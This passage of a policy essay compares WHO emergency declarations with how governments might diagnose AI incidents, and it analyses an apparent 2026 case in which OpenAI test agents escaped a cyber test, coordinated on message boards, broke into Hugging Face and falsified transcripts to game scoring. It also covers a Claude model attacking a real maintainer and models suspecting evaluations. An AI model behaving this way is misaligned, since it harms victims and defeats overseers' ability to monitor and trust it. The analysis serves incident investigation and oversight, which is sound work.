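*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, a critique written after the epidemic, also blames the criteria. It argues that a country's need for outside help should be a primary reason to declare an emergency, because case numbers are always low at first. The equivalent for an AI event might be an owner's inability to switch off its own system. Engineers could notice this long before they know how many machines the system has reached.

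### Three refusals over Ebola in Congo

Another Ebola outbreak began in eastern Congo in August 2018. Committees advised against declaring an emergency in October 2018, in April 2019 and again on 14 June 2019. By then about 1,400 people had died and the disease had crossed into Uganda. On 14 July health workers confirmed a case in Goma, a city with an international airport. Three days later, a fourth meeting led to a declaration.

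The committee's reasons for refusing drew more criticism than the refusals. In April 2019 it said there was "no added benefit" in a declaration. In June it considered the risk of spread beyond the region low and the risk that a declaration would damage Congo's economy high. The three criteria include neither the benefit of a declaration nor its effect on the economy.

The committee had grounds for caution. During the West African epidemic, many governments had restricted trade and travel against WHO's advice, which made it harder to send help. A sensible adviser might hesitate if a declaration would cause more such restrictions. But a health minister in Rwanda, next door, could not have known whether "no" meant that the danger was small or that a declaration would do no good. The same confusion between facts and consequences can distort one government's estimates, and here it affected a public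 verdict that other governments relied on.

A body that judges AI events could avoid this by giving two separate answers, one on the danger and one on whether a public declaration would help. In the bank case, it might tell both governments that the intruder is probably spreading, and advise them not to announce it until the banks have enough cash to withstand a run.

### COVID-19 and mpox

Jee (2020), who sat on the COVID-19 committee, reports in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that it had 15 members. It met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when there were fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all in China. The members split almost evenly over whether to declare an emergency. Some thought it was too early, and objected that their only choices were a full emergency or nothing. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare an emergency.

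On 30 January the committee met again and advised declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so that day. Confirmed cases had risen to 7,818 in 19 countries, more than ten times the number a week earlier, though part of the increase came from wider testing. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which governments had asked WHO to set up, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. It also recommended that in future WHO lean toward declaring an emergency when a disease spreads through the air.

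Tedros treated a divided committee differently in 2022. Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, was spreading in many countries where it had been rare. In June, a committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, six members were in favour and nine against. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, when there were about 17,000 cases in 75 countries. It was the first time a Director-General had gone against most of the committee.

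The opponents had pointed out that few patients became seriously ill, that most cases were among men who have sex with men, and that a declaration could stigmatise them. The supporters thought that cases would keep rising and that the count was too low. WHO published both sets of reasons, although the Regulations give Emergency Committee members no right to a written dissent. Members of the Review Committee, which advises on the Regulations themselves, do have that right. A government that disagreed with Tedros could therefore see which of his advisers' arguments it agreed with.

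Cases fell within a few months, but this does not show who was right, because the declaration may have helped and many of the men most at risk had also got vaccinated or changed their behaviour.

### A declaration before the committee met

On Friday 15 May 2026, officials confirmed an outbreak of the Bundibugyo virus, a rare form of Ebola, in north-eastern Congo. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency that Sunday, according to PBS's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*. In remarks that WHO (2026) published on 20 May, he said he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening a committee. He had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda beforehand.

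Congo had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains why such a small number was alarming. Laboratories had tested 13 samples from several areas, and eight were positive. If the same share of the suspected cases were real, there would have been about 150 cases (246 × 8/13), though this is a rough estimate because the samples were not randomly selected. Two travellers from Congo, with no apparent link to each other, had also tested positive within 24 hours in Kampala, Uganda's capital. If infected people were reaching Kampala separately, there were probably many more in Congo.

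The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the decision. By the following day Congo had 51 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected ones.

Tedros decided that there was an emergency before the committee had advised him. A strict lawyer might object, because the Regulations list the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider in making that decision. But they also provide that, when the affected state agrees, the committee's job is to advise on recommendations. Tedros could use this shorter route because Congo and Uganda cooperated; WHO thanked both for their frankness. If a government had denied the outbreak, he would have had to wait up to 48 hours and then hear the committee.

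### Whether committees apply the criteria consistently

In 2020, Lucia Mullen and four colleagues published the most thorough check to date. They read 66 public statements that committees had made about nine outbreaks, and recorded which of the three criteria each committee relied on and how it explained its advice. They found that committees interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them unevenly, and often failed to say which ones an event had met.

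The wording of refusals supports that finding. In 13 refusals before October 2018, committees said that an event did not meet the conditions or did not constitute an emergency. In October 2018 the committee said that WHO should not declare one "at this time", and in April 2019 it said that a declaration would bring no added benefit. A committee on MERS, a coronavirus that emerged in Saudi Arabia, never advised a declaration, although the disease reached more than 24 countries and had killed 876 people by May 2020. The committee may have been right, since most infections occurred in hospitals and the virus did not spread steadily among the public.

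The experts may have discussed every criterion carefully and then agreed on a vague public statement. But a government deciding whether to trust their verdict sees only the statement, so for that purpose the vagueness is a fault.

In a 2018 study of H1N1, Ebola and Zika, Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg measured how long it took to detect each outbreak and how much longer WHO took to declare an emergency. The most severe outbreaks did not get the quickest declarations. Hoffman and Silverberg suggested that WHO moved faster when Americans were infected and when the outbreak did not coincide with holidays. With so few outbreaks, almost any pattern could be a coincidence, but even a suspicion of favoring Americans would damage a body that judged events between the United States and China.

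Researchers have found similar problems at the first step, where governments decide what to report. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, concluded that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve these decisions. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, a 2026 article on African health security, notes that critics still frequently question who sits on the committees, how they deliberate and how they apply the criteria.

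More prescriptive criteria would make verdicts easier to predict, but like triggers fixed in advance, they could miss an event that nobody foresaw. WHO could keep its broad criteria and still require the committee to state in writing whether each one was met, and on what evidence. Outsiders could then compare verdicts.

### A yes-or-no verdict or a graded one

The members who complained in January 2020 that they had no middle option wanted an intermediate level of warning, and some governments agreed. But proposals for a lower tier failed, and when states amended the Regulations in June 2024, they added a higher one, called a "pandemic emergency" (Zhang and Guo, 2025, *To tier or not to tier*).

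The new tier took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, and for a few others a year later, under the timetable in a notice from WHO (2024). The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amended text. A pandemic emergency is an international health emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely within and between several countries.
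- It is more than their health systems can cope with.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society.

A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so the Director-General does not have to wait for the harm to occur. After declaring an international health emergency, the Director-General must also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency. In May 2026, Tedros and the committee both judged that the Ebola outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

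A graded verdict, such as a probability, can be more useful than a yes or no to governments with different amounts to lose. In an earlier example, two countries had the same evidence about a runaway AI system, but one should have acted at a probability of 10% and the other at 40%. If an outside panel declared an emergency whenever it put the probability above 25%, the second country would not know whether to act on a "yes", which could mean 30% or 90%, and the first would not know whether it could safely ignore a "no", which could mean 5% or 20%. If the panel published its estimate instead, each government could compare it with its own threshold.

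WHO already grades risk alongside its yes-or-no verdict. On 22 May 2026 it rated the risk from Ebola as "very high" for Congo, "high" for Uganda and for countries bordering the outbreak, and "low" elsewhere. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) contains separate recommendations for each group. A body judging an AI event could do the same for countries where the intruder is active, countries with connected banks, and all other countries.

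But each added grade creates another boundary to argue over, and a new top grade can make the one below it look less serious. The declaration of May 2026 was only the second-highest level of alert, as Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* pointed out, whereas the same declaration in 2019 had been the highest. A finance minister who wanted to delay spending could cite that difference.

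The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant, Japan's regulator rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. The only earlier level 7 accident was Chernobyl, which released roughly ten times as much radioactive material.

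The rating rose in April largely because officials had better estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped, most of it in March. Someone following the ratings might have thought the accident was still getting worse. A graded verdict can change because the danger has grown or because officials have learned more about it. These call for different responses, so whoever issues a new grade should say which has happened.

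Other governments made their own judgments before the official rating. On 15 March the head of France's nuclear safety authority said the accident had already reached level 6. The United States advised its citizens to stay 80 km from the plant, while Japan was evacuating people within 20 km. Under this scale, the country where an accident happens rates it, and has reasons to rate it low at first. The scale's designers also meant it to inform the public, not to decide whom to evacuate. Rivals who adopt a graded scale for AI events should not leave the grading to the state whose company built the system.

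### Consensus or one accountable decider

Two governments could require a joint verdict, let one person decide, or allow either side to raise the alarm. The choice affects how often they will miss a danger and how often they will declare a false one. Suppose each government has a team of experts who recognise a real danger 80% of the time and mistake a harmless event for a danger 10% of the time. If the two teams' mistakes are independent, the rules compare as follows:

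| Rule | Real dangers declared | Harmless events declared |
|---|---|---|
| One team decides | 80% | 10% |
| Both teams must agree | 64% (0.8 × 0.8) | 1% (0.1 × 0.1) |
| Either team can declare | 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) | 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) |

Requiring agreement nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than a third of the real dangers. Teams that see the same logs will often make the same mistakes, so the differences between rules would be smaller in practice. Rivals may also vote for political reasons, and requiring agreement could then miss far more than a third of the dangers.

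The better rule depends on what a declaration requires. Either government should be able to make a declaration that only obliges both sides to save their logs and join a call, but both should have to agree to one that commits them to shutting down their payment systems.

Africa has had something close to the "either" rule since its public health agency, Africa CDC, gained the power to declare continental emergencies. In August 2024, Africa CDC declared one over mpox a day before WHO declared an international emergency. In 2026, WHO declared an emergency first, and Africa CDC was still consulting its experts on whether to follow, according to *Day Zero* (2026), a statement by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. Having two bodies makes it less likely that one hesitant leader will delay the alarm, but they may confuse people if they disagree.

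WHO's record contains evidence for and against letting one person decide. In 2022 and 2026 a single decider could act without waiting for a majority. In 2014 a single decider delayed the decision for months, and in January 2020 Tedros could have declared an emergency despite the committee's split but did not. The Regulations allowed a quick decision every time, so the outcome depended on the person and the political pressure on them.

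Unanimous experts can also be wrong. In April 2019, the committee unanimously saw no added benefit in a declaration, and three months later a committee on the same outbreak advised one. The outbreak had grown in the meantime, but observers had warned in April that it would.

But when one person decides, everyone knows who is accountable. Tedros had to explain in public why he overruled nine of his advisers. When a committee decides by consensus, each member can blame the others for a delay. The 2024 amendments make the decider's reasoning easier to check. The Director-General must now share the supporting evidence and the committee's composition with all states, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* notes.

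### What governments did after a declaration

WHO cannot force a government to act on a declaration. The Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month, finding that many states did little while they waited to see how the virus would spread. Many took strong measures only in March, when hospitals were filling up and WHO had begun to call the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal force under the Regulations at the time.

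The week lost in January probably mattered less than the argument over it suggests, since a government that ignored the declaration of 30 January would probably have ignored one on 23 January too. A shared diagnosis also may not be what every crisis needs most. In February 2020 nearly every government had the same official verdict, but they still responded in very different ways. Some lacked tests and equipment, and others doubted that the danger would reach them.

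Declarations have had some practical effects. According to Jee, the COVID-19 declaration was partly meant to warn countries with weak health systems to prepare. The 2026 declaration began the countdown for the "100 Days Mission", an international effort to develop tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of a new threat. In June WHO (2026) and Africa CDC launched a six-month plan and hoped to raise $518 million for it. On 18 August, day 93, Tedros reported that two vaccines had entered human trials, though no vaccine or treatment for the virus had approval. But experts said at the time of the 2024 mpox declaration that it did little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries quickly, PBS reported.

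The fastest declaration in WHO's history did not stop the 2026 outbreak. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reported 5,021 confirmed cases and 2,378 deaths in Congo by mid-August, and quoted Tedros calling the epidemic "far from being under control". He added that the virus had had a big head start. By the committee's third meeting, on 17 November, the totals had passed 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to remarks published by WHO (2026). Ten days later WHO (2026) updated its recommendations, calling for better security and faster research.

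Uganda got the same verdict on the same day and did much better than Congo. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the report of a meeting in August, praised Uganda for controlling the disease quickly, with no new cases since 16 July. This suggests that each country's ability to respond mattered more than the wording or timing of the verdict, although the comparison is not a fair test, because Uganda started with two imported cases and Congo had a large hidden outbreak in a war zone. For an AI event, the ability to respond might include a tested way to disconnect the banks, and staff who can keep working while the banks are disconnected.

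### The American withdrawal

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump began the process. It had rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, so the pandemic emergency tier does not apply to it.

The withdrawal did not stop WHO from giving a verdict. Less than four months later, Tedros declared the Ebola emergency within two days of the outbreak's confirmation. The effect on the response is harder to judge, because the loss of WHO's largest funder coincided with cuts to other US health aid and with the fighting in Congo.

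A body set up by two rival states to judge AI events would not survive either one leaving, because only the other's opinion would remain, whereas WHO can lose a member and still have more than 190 others. Adding countries that both rivals trade with would make the body harder to abandon, but it would also mean sharing secrets with more people.

### What could carry over to AI events

Several of WHO's rules would work without WHO. If the affected state had to respond by a deadline and could not postpone the hearing, its government could not delay a verdict on its own company's AI system. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 48 hours. In the bank case, two hours might be enough for a first hearing.

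A government that reports losing control of an AI system may fear that other countries will ban its companies' AI products, much as governments with an outbreak fear travel bans. WHO tries to reduce that fear by keeping early reports confidential and by advising against border closures, as it did in May 2026. A body for AI events could also keep early reports confidential and recommend that other states not punish governments that report promptly. WHO's experience suggests that some states would ignore the recommendation.

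Expiry dates would suit AI events too, because the first verdict will often rest on little evidence. A recommendation to disconnect certain banks could lapse after 24 hours unless renewed, so a mistaken one would not last. The decider would also have to say when the emergency was over, which is easy to neglect. The polio emergency declared in 2014 is still in force more than 12 years later, and it probably no longer alarms anyone.

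Other strengths come from WHO's membership and legal authority. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* describes an organisation that includes almost every country and has had a mandate since 1948 to direct and coordinate international health work. States are legally required to report to it. Its members elect the Director-General, so no single government can claim to own the result. Two rival states have no wider membership to elect someone for them, and each would probably block any candidate it suspected of favouring the other.

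WHO also usually judges events that nobody is suspected of causing on purpose. When it declares an Ebola emergency, it doesn't imply that Congo attacked Uganda. COVID-19 was an exception, with quarrels over its origins and who was to blame. In an AI event, each state is likely to suspect its rival from the first hour, and a verdict that a system is out of control may sound like a judgment of the country that built it.

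Rivals might still accept an outside decider with very limited powers. WHO's Director-General cannot order a government to do anything, and states remain free to reach their own conclusions. A neutral chair for AI events could be limited in the same way. The chair would hear both sides, say how dangerous the event appears to be, and recommend what to do for the next few hours. Each government would keep its right to act alone, but if it ignored the chair's advice, it would have to explain why to its own public and to its rival.

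## Diagnosing an AI event in practice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face. The two companies investigated separately for several days before they realised they were looking at the same event. Both have since published detailed accounts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after investigating with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

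### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out all of it. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys that give access to a service. The company had informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model was driving the agents. It said the model could be either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one without safeguards.

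Both possibilities assumed that an attacker was using someone else's model. In fact, a developer was testing its own models and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Hugging Face's one clue to this was that the intruder's software seemed to be built on security research tools, which criminals can also use. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

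Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company. Sherman (2026) pointed out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese model had helped defend an American company against an attack by an American model. Anyone staffing an incident line should have a model ready that runs on local machines and will not refuse to analyze attack logs.

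### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had accessed its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws, but saw no connection to Hugging Face.

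OpenAI's staff found the connection the next day. The agents had stored files on an outside service, and these files included Hugging Face credentials. When the staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already cancelled two because an intruder had taken them. This match alone did not prove that the agents were the intruder, since they had found some of their credentials exposed on the internet, where someone else could have found them too. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. An unrelated intruder would have been very unlikely to leave all three traces.

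The two companies needed to compare only a few items to reach the same interpretation. They had been in touch since 17 July, but as supplier and customer, so they apparently had no reason to compare traces. The delay mattered because the agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, gaining full control of a group of machines there. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, its own systems were secure, but the event was continuing elsewhere.

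People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). That fits OpenAI's own dates, because Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July.

### Warnings since May

OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Its technical report traces the behaviour to 8 May, when an agent could not reach the files it needed for a training task and tried to get around the restrictions. On 12 May another agent left a note asking others for a missing file. By late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

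On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which the agents were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team found signs of serious tampering, repaired the service and restarted cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

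Detection therefore worked at least three times, but each time the diagnosis was too mild. The security team sensibly asked which flaw the agents had used and how to close it, but did not ask what the agents would do if they found another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. If a foreign government had called OpenAI on 7 July, OpenAI might have honestly told it that the problem was over.

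The readings changed as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff on call | Odd behaviour in a test that could continue | A security alert traced to the test |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI's security team | A security fault, now repaired | An outage and signs of tampering |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An attack by AI agents, model unknown | More than 17,000 recorded actions |
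| 17 July | OpenAI | Another company's breach that might affect its data | Hugging Face's disclosure |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its own test, with no link to Hugging Face | A new security alert |
| 20 July | Both companies | Probably one event, caused by OpenAI's agents | Matching credentials, server address and storage account |
| 21 July | OpenAI, in public | Its agents broke in to get solutions to the test | Preliminary review |
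| 26 August | OpenAI | A "warning shot", with precursors since May | Full review of its records |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood | The agents mainly sought ways to fool the test's scoring | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages |

### What the outside investigators did

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned to stay for two days at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in their material, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all.

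The team's two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, it added a much larger set containing every agent that a simple search linked to the message board. To check for missing agents, the team took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of each message's author. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

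About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring software. OpenAI (2026) had said on 21 July that they broke in to obtain solutions to the test, but METR found that many already had the answers because they had worked out a way to cheat. These agents believed that the software would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the intrusion.

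An analyst looking for who stood to gain would therefore have had no reason to suspect OpenAI's agents. The two readings also suggest different precautions. Owners can keep answers off the internet if their agents are searching for them, but agents trying to fool the scoring might target any system that could hold information about it. By 26 August OpenAI had added the agents' mistaken belief about scoring to its explanation, though it still called the search for solutions online a primary driver.

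Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. This is good evidence that impossible tasks helped start the trouble, but agents with solvable tasks might still have joined in, because many agents also wrote that they wanted to help the others.

### Whether the investigation was independent

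METR did not charge OpenAI for the work, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to do it. Readers have stronger reasons than this to doubt the work, most of them in METR's own report.

OpenAI limited the team to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the first message boards in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents hid their actions. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. Anyone judging how dangerous an event is would want answers to all four of these excluded questions.

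OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. It allowed the team to publish thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report had more than a hundred. It removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. It commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the team made some changes in response.

METR also depends on AI companies for access. It admits in its report that its team worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

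METR says it stands by its substantive conclusions despite these pressures. It had agreed with OpenAI beforehand that it could describe the terms of the work, and it states at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important, except where noted. The team also considers early access so valuable that the case sets a strong precedent.

The reply is reasonable as far as the seven questions go. OpenAI gave the team material that made the company look bad, and twice supplied more when asked. But the public has to trust METR that the removed details were unimportant, and a rival government probably would not. It would want to send its own expert or help choose the examiner. It would also want a say in which dates the investigation covers, because an owner who sets them can leave out the first warnings without hiding any files.

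### Reading a thousand transcripts with AI

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so three people could not have read them in six days. The team had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search the material and write summaries, which came to more than a thousand pages. Like Hugging Face, the team ran into safety filters at first, but OpenAI then switched them off for the investigation.

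The AI analysts made mistakes that the team missed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

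Worse, the investigators had partly relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise the evidence, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion. METR found no sign that its analysis was deceptive, but could not rule it out.

A model from a different developer would have made a better second reader, because it would be less likely to have the same biases. OpenAI could have run an open-weight model on a computer in its offices, without sending its files anywhere. Two governments investigating together could each bring a model and give both models the same files. People could then read for themselves the passages that the models summarized differently.

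### How far to trust logs and written reasoning

The agents had altered some of the evidence. They expected the scoring software to read their transcripts, so they experimented with ways to falsify them. METR found that they had succeeded in parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

All the alterations the team found were small, obvious trials, and none concealed an important step. The agents also seem to have been trying to deceive software rather than people. But the search missed some known cases, and a more skilful alteration would have been harder to notice. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because machines had restarted. The team estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

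The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did so, because they had little reason to, but it could not be sure. An owner who discovers that a system is misbehaving should immediately copy the records somewhere the system cannot reach.

Records held by someone else are the best protection against such tampering. Hugging Face's technical timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions from logs that the agents left on a computing service outside OpenAI. The last action was on 13 July, the same day that OpenAI's transcripts show the agents losing access to Hugging Face. This match is more reassuring than the agreement between METR and OpenAI, because they both worked from OpenAI's files.

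The agents' written reasoning was unusually frank. Some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised, and then carried on. Others discussed how to fake a record. These admissions are more credible than denials would be, because a transcript edited to make an agent look innocent would be unlikely to contain them. METR noticed that the agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen it. METR does not know why. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on this reasoning, so they have not learned to be careful about what they write in it.

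If that is right, written reasoning is good evidence only about models trained in a similar way. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might produce it and still do the same things. Investigators should therefore ask how the developer trained the model before they rely on its reasoning. They should also treat a written plan to deceive as strong evidence, but the absence of one as weak evidence.

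### Replaying an incident under changed conditions

Records show what a system did, but to find out why, investigators can put the same model back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it behaves differently. METR could not do this with the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and removed its own researchers' access to it. Those were sensible ways to contain a dangerous system, but they also ruled out one of the best ways to understand it. A compromise would be to keep one sealed copy for replays on an isolated machine.

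The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, had an incident of its own to diagnose in July 2026. It was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

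A charitable explanation was that the model took the maintainer for part of the exercise. If so, telling it that the target was a real person with no part in the test should make it attack less often. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replays in which the model was told this and attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful.

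These results count against the charitable explanation but don't eliminate it, because the model may not have believed what it was told. They also show that asking a model what it thinks of an action is a poor way to predict whether the model will take that action. If a government let its rival do no more than interview a suspected model, the rival would learn very little about how the model is likely to act.

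Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know whether they were safer or only more suspicious. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. It was not necessarily convinced of this, but there were few runs in which it clearly took the situation to be real.

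Replays can give misleading results if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model attacks in 40% of runs when it believes the situation is real, but in 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of replays, investigators will see an attack in about 6% of them (0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 40%) and underestimate the real rate by a factor of about six. The error can also go the other way, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more often.

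If investigators counted only the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, they would have 20 left out of 500 replays, too few to rule out that it misbehaves one time in ten. The model might also suspect a test without saying so. A replay built from the incident's actual files should arouse less suspicion than one written from scratch, which is another reason to preserve the records early.

Two governments that plan a replay should agree beforehand on which detail to change and how to count the runs in which the model identifies the situation as a possible test. For now, a replay is fairly convincing only if it reproduces dangerous behaviour, which shows at least that the model is capable of it.

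### How governments read the event

American authorities first learned of the intrusion when its victim reported it as a crime. After OpenAI's admission, members of Congress treated the intrusion as a question of how AI companies secure their testing. On 31 July, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the chairman and the senior minority member of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI to ask about the limits of safeguards and the security of the places where companies develop and test models.

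European officials treated it as a possible breach of the EU's AI Act. They were also dealing with a second case, in which an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies told EU officials about their incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

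The companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, as saying the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. In October, three months after the intrusion, the Commission was also asking whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

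It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question, and lawyers dispute the answer, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, but people familiar with the Commission's plans argue that the companies may still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and it could open formal investigations that month or in January. A company found in breach could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

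OpenAI also sent the Commission a report about a separate event in the spring, when its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Companies must report serious incidents without undue delay. A report before July could also have helped with the diagnosis, because officials could then have recognised the coordination at Hugging Face as something OpenAI's agents had done before.

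President Xi called for international cooperation on AI in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure. But Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says that Washington and Beijing spent that week arguing about whose models other countries should use. *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper published by China's science ministry, reported on the intrusion on 29 August. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, the report drew heavily on the investigators' findings and Western media, and repeated OpenAI's description of the event as a warning.

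There is no public sign that any two governments assessed the intrusion together, or that Washington told Beijing about it directly. The closest thing to a joint diagnosis was between the two companies, which began investigating together after OpenAI's admission, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* In the British incident, a government institute and a foreign company each published an assessment of the same event.

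Governments nevertheless ended up with much the same account of the facts, because OpenAI had published one and nobody had a reason to dispute it. The account was easy to believe because OpenAI blamed itself. If OpenAI had denied any part in the intrusion, investigators would still have had its server's address, but they would have had to work out whether OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face or was another victim of the same intruder. A similar question involving an American platform and a Chinese laboratory would have been much harder to settle.

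### The same case, step by step

Suppose an official had used the methods for weighing explanations on 16 July, with only Hugging Face's disclosure to go on. Rough judgements might have looked like this:

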